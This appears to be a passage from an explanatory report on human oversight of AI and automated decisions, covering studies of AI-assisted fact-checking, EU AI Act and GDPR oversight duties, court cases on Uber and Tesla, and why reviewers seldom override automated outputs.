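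Other kinds of help can be more useful than a probability. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds on the sentences their fact-checker found doubtful. People were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Also showing the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than without help.

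Xu and colleagues found a similar result when they showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

Even the best kind of help may become less useful once people have practised. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after practice and found that individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the doubtful sentences, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were alone.

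## Laws that require human oversight and who is held responsible

An organisation that refers only doubtful cases to a person automates the rest, and EU law restricts this for some decisions. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits when important decisions about people can be made without human involvement.

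### What the AI Act requires

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in hiring, education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The abilities it lists match the five steps of an override fairly closely.

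| Step of the override | What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| The abnormality is visible | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it runs |
| The person notices it | Detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias |
| The person judges the output wrong | Interpret the output correctly |
| The person decides to object | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
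| The person acts in time | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar, so that it halts safely |

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so in some cases watching may be enough. It does not generally require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each of them stops 60% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop 84% of false matches and reject nearly 10% of true ones. They will stop fewer false matches if both find the same faces confusing. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities.

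The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A model already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can limit Article 14 for certain products if other EU law protects people equally well.

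Much of the automation that people supervise falls outside these rules. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to a system like Autopilot, and Annex III doesn't list coding agents.

### A capable overseer, but no measured hit rate

Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for human overseers, or requires anyone to measure either rate. The Act does require the provider to document the machine's expected accuracy. A hospital could therefore know how often its scan-reading program is wrong but not how often its radiologists catch the mistakes.

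Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a provider who warns overseers about automation bias must also check that the warning works, because the law requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". This reading is plausible, and it is useful because general warnings had inconsistent effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments. No court can settle the question until the duties apply.

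They also point out that Article 14 gives the provider the duty concerning automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and staffing. They would read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes of automation bias that deployers control.

Proving a breach would be difficult because a single bad decision rarely shows that someone deferred to the machine. A court would probably rely on experts, who could check the records for signs such as approvals seconds apart. For some decisions, it isn't clear which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider considers a result unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. If the program picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the ratio is 75% and the list fails the provider's test, but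 one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who passes the list may have missed an error or may have reasonably judged the list to be fair. Calculating a hit rate therefore requires agreement on what counts as an error.

Because the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, it may also encourage providers to design systems that prompt too many objections. Mistaken rejections would harm deployers and the people whose correct decisions an overseer reversed.

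The 2026 amendments moved the law further from requiring measured ability. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy". Some companies seem to expect little scrutiny. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight.

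Even diligent overseers may lack the information they need. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring systems. They warn that a developer who builds on another company's language model may not get the technical details needed to show compliance, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the finished system.

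### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does. The right does not apply where a contract makes such a decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A lender whose system deferred some decisions to a person would need one of these exceptions for every significant decision the system made alone.

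An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so courts have had to consider how much that person must do. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found the staff's involvement to be little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had.

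Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Merely having a bank employee sign the refusal therefore doesn't exempt the score from Article 22.

This is a more realistic test than asking whether a person was present, but how closely people follow a score is ambiguous evidence because careful and careless reviewers may both approve nearly everything, as with permission prompts. The Amsterdam court's questions about competence and procedure help to tell them apart, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

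The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU data law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have removed that amendment from an early compromise text. The Council agreed its position on the revision in October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing article stays in force until the Council and Parliament adopt a new text.

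### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which people mostly do poorly. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer critics by saying that an official always has the final say. The agency can also blame that official when something goes wrong.

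Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His first point is well supported. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and most of the bail judges did worse than the program they could override. But the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did well when scores were too low, so oversight does not always fail. This variation is a good reason to demand evidence about each arrangement. Collecting it by planting errors takes work, but an agency that makes thousands of decisions about people's lives can reasonably be expected to do it.

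One reply to Green is that oversight serves purposes that a detection rate doesn't measure. A person who has lost a benefit may want to explain her circumstances to someone who can change the decision. Many people also think it undignified for a formula alone to decide whether to jail someone. Courts and voters can demand reasons from an official. Laux and Ruschemeier note that legal proceedings have no standard of correctness outside the procedure itself, so a detection rate would leave out much of what matters.

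This is a strong argument for giving people a hearing, but a much weaker one for having a clerk approve outputs all day without meeting anyone they affect. A hearing can also improve accuracy, because the person may bring facts the model lacked. But it protects only people who know they can appeal and have the time and confidence to do it, so decisions that nobody appeals still need a check. An official who lacks the power to change a decision also provides little dignity or accountability.

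### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gave a name to Green's worry about blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

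The criminal case over the Uber crash in Tempe largely fits her account. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. The operator did have some control, but no criminal court judged Uber's decisions about the car's braking and staffing. Uber settled with the victim's family.

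In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla (*Benavides v. Tesla*). It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

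The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had. The first would have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, the second would have used a camera to check the driver's attention, and the third would have braked for hazards outside the lane. The first and third would have reduced the car's reliance on the driver rather than improved his supervision.

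The business group replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the driver had overridden the car's own safety functions by pressing the accelerator. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The driver's use of the accelerator matters because it means the car did not simply fail while the driver watched. The braking trade-off is also real, and Uber and Ford faced versions of it. But neither point is a strong argument against a camera or a limit on where Autopilot works, and General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017.

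The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the region's federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the figures above, that limit would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $172 million.

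If the verdict stands, it will show that the person at the controls doesn't always bear all the blame. The jury assigned most of it to the driver but also considered what Tesla could have done. One case concerned an operator's crime and the other a product's design, so the result may depend heavily on who brings a case and against whom. The business group warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from offering driver assistance. They might, but a company that pays nothing when the people supervising its system fail has little financial reason to stop relying on them.

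### When staff can actually say no

Staff may be unable to use an override in practice even if the rules allow it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) describes an example from the country's job centres. From 2014, a program used registration data and an interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but official figures showed that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

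That rate alone doesn't prove that the staff were careless. The reported reasons for it were that staff lacked time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors and thought the program was objective. Poland ended the scheme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to set the rules for using people's data.

Lack of time limits the hit rate. Suppose a clerk has seven hours for 100 cases, and a proper check takes ten minutes while approving a result without checking it takes two. She can check 27 cases and must approve the other 73. Unless she can tell in advance which cases are doubtful, she will stop at most about 27% of the errors, however good her judgment is. Article 26 mentions "necessary support" but sets no minimum time per case.

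Staff can also have less authority to override a system than they appear to. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor's approval to turn down a "mandatory" case. Such a rule can prevent careless overrides, but it makes objecting harder than agreeing. Also asking staff to give brief reasons for a sample of their decisions to agree would reduce that difference.

Penalties affect how much evidence a person needs before objecting. In the earlier formula, that depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other, and a worker will naturally consider the consequences for herself. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, her d′ is 1.9, and her employer considers a missed error ten times as bad as a mistaken rejection. By that standard, she should stop about 40% of errors. But suppose a mistaken rejection is five times as bad for her as a missed error, because supervisors question rejections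 and nobody traces missed errors back to her. Her own best policy is then to stop about 1% of errors.

Punishing a reviewer only for missed errors would push her towards rejecting anything doubtful. An employer who wants useful overrides has to accept some mistaken objections made in good faith. The employer also has to check samples of both approvals and rejections, so that reviewers can't avoid blame by always choosing one or the other.
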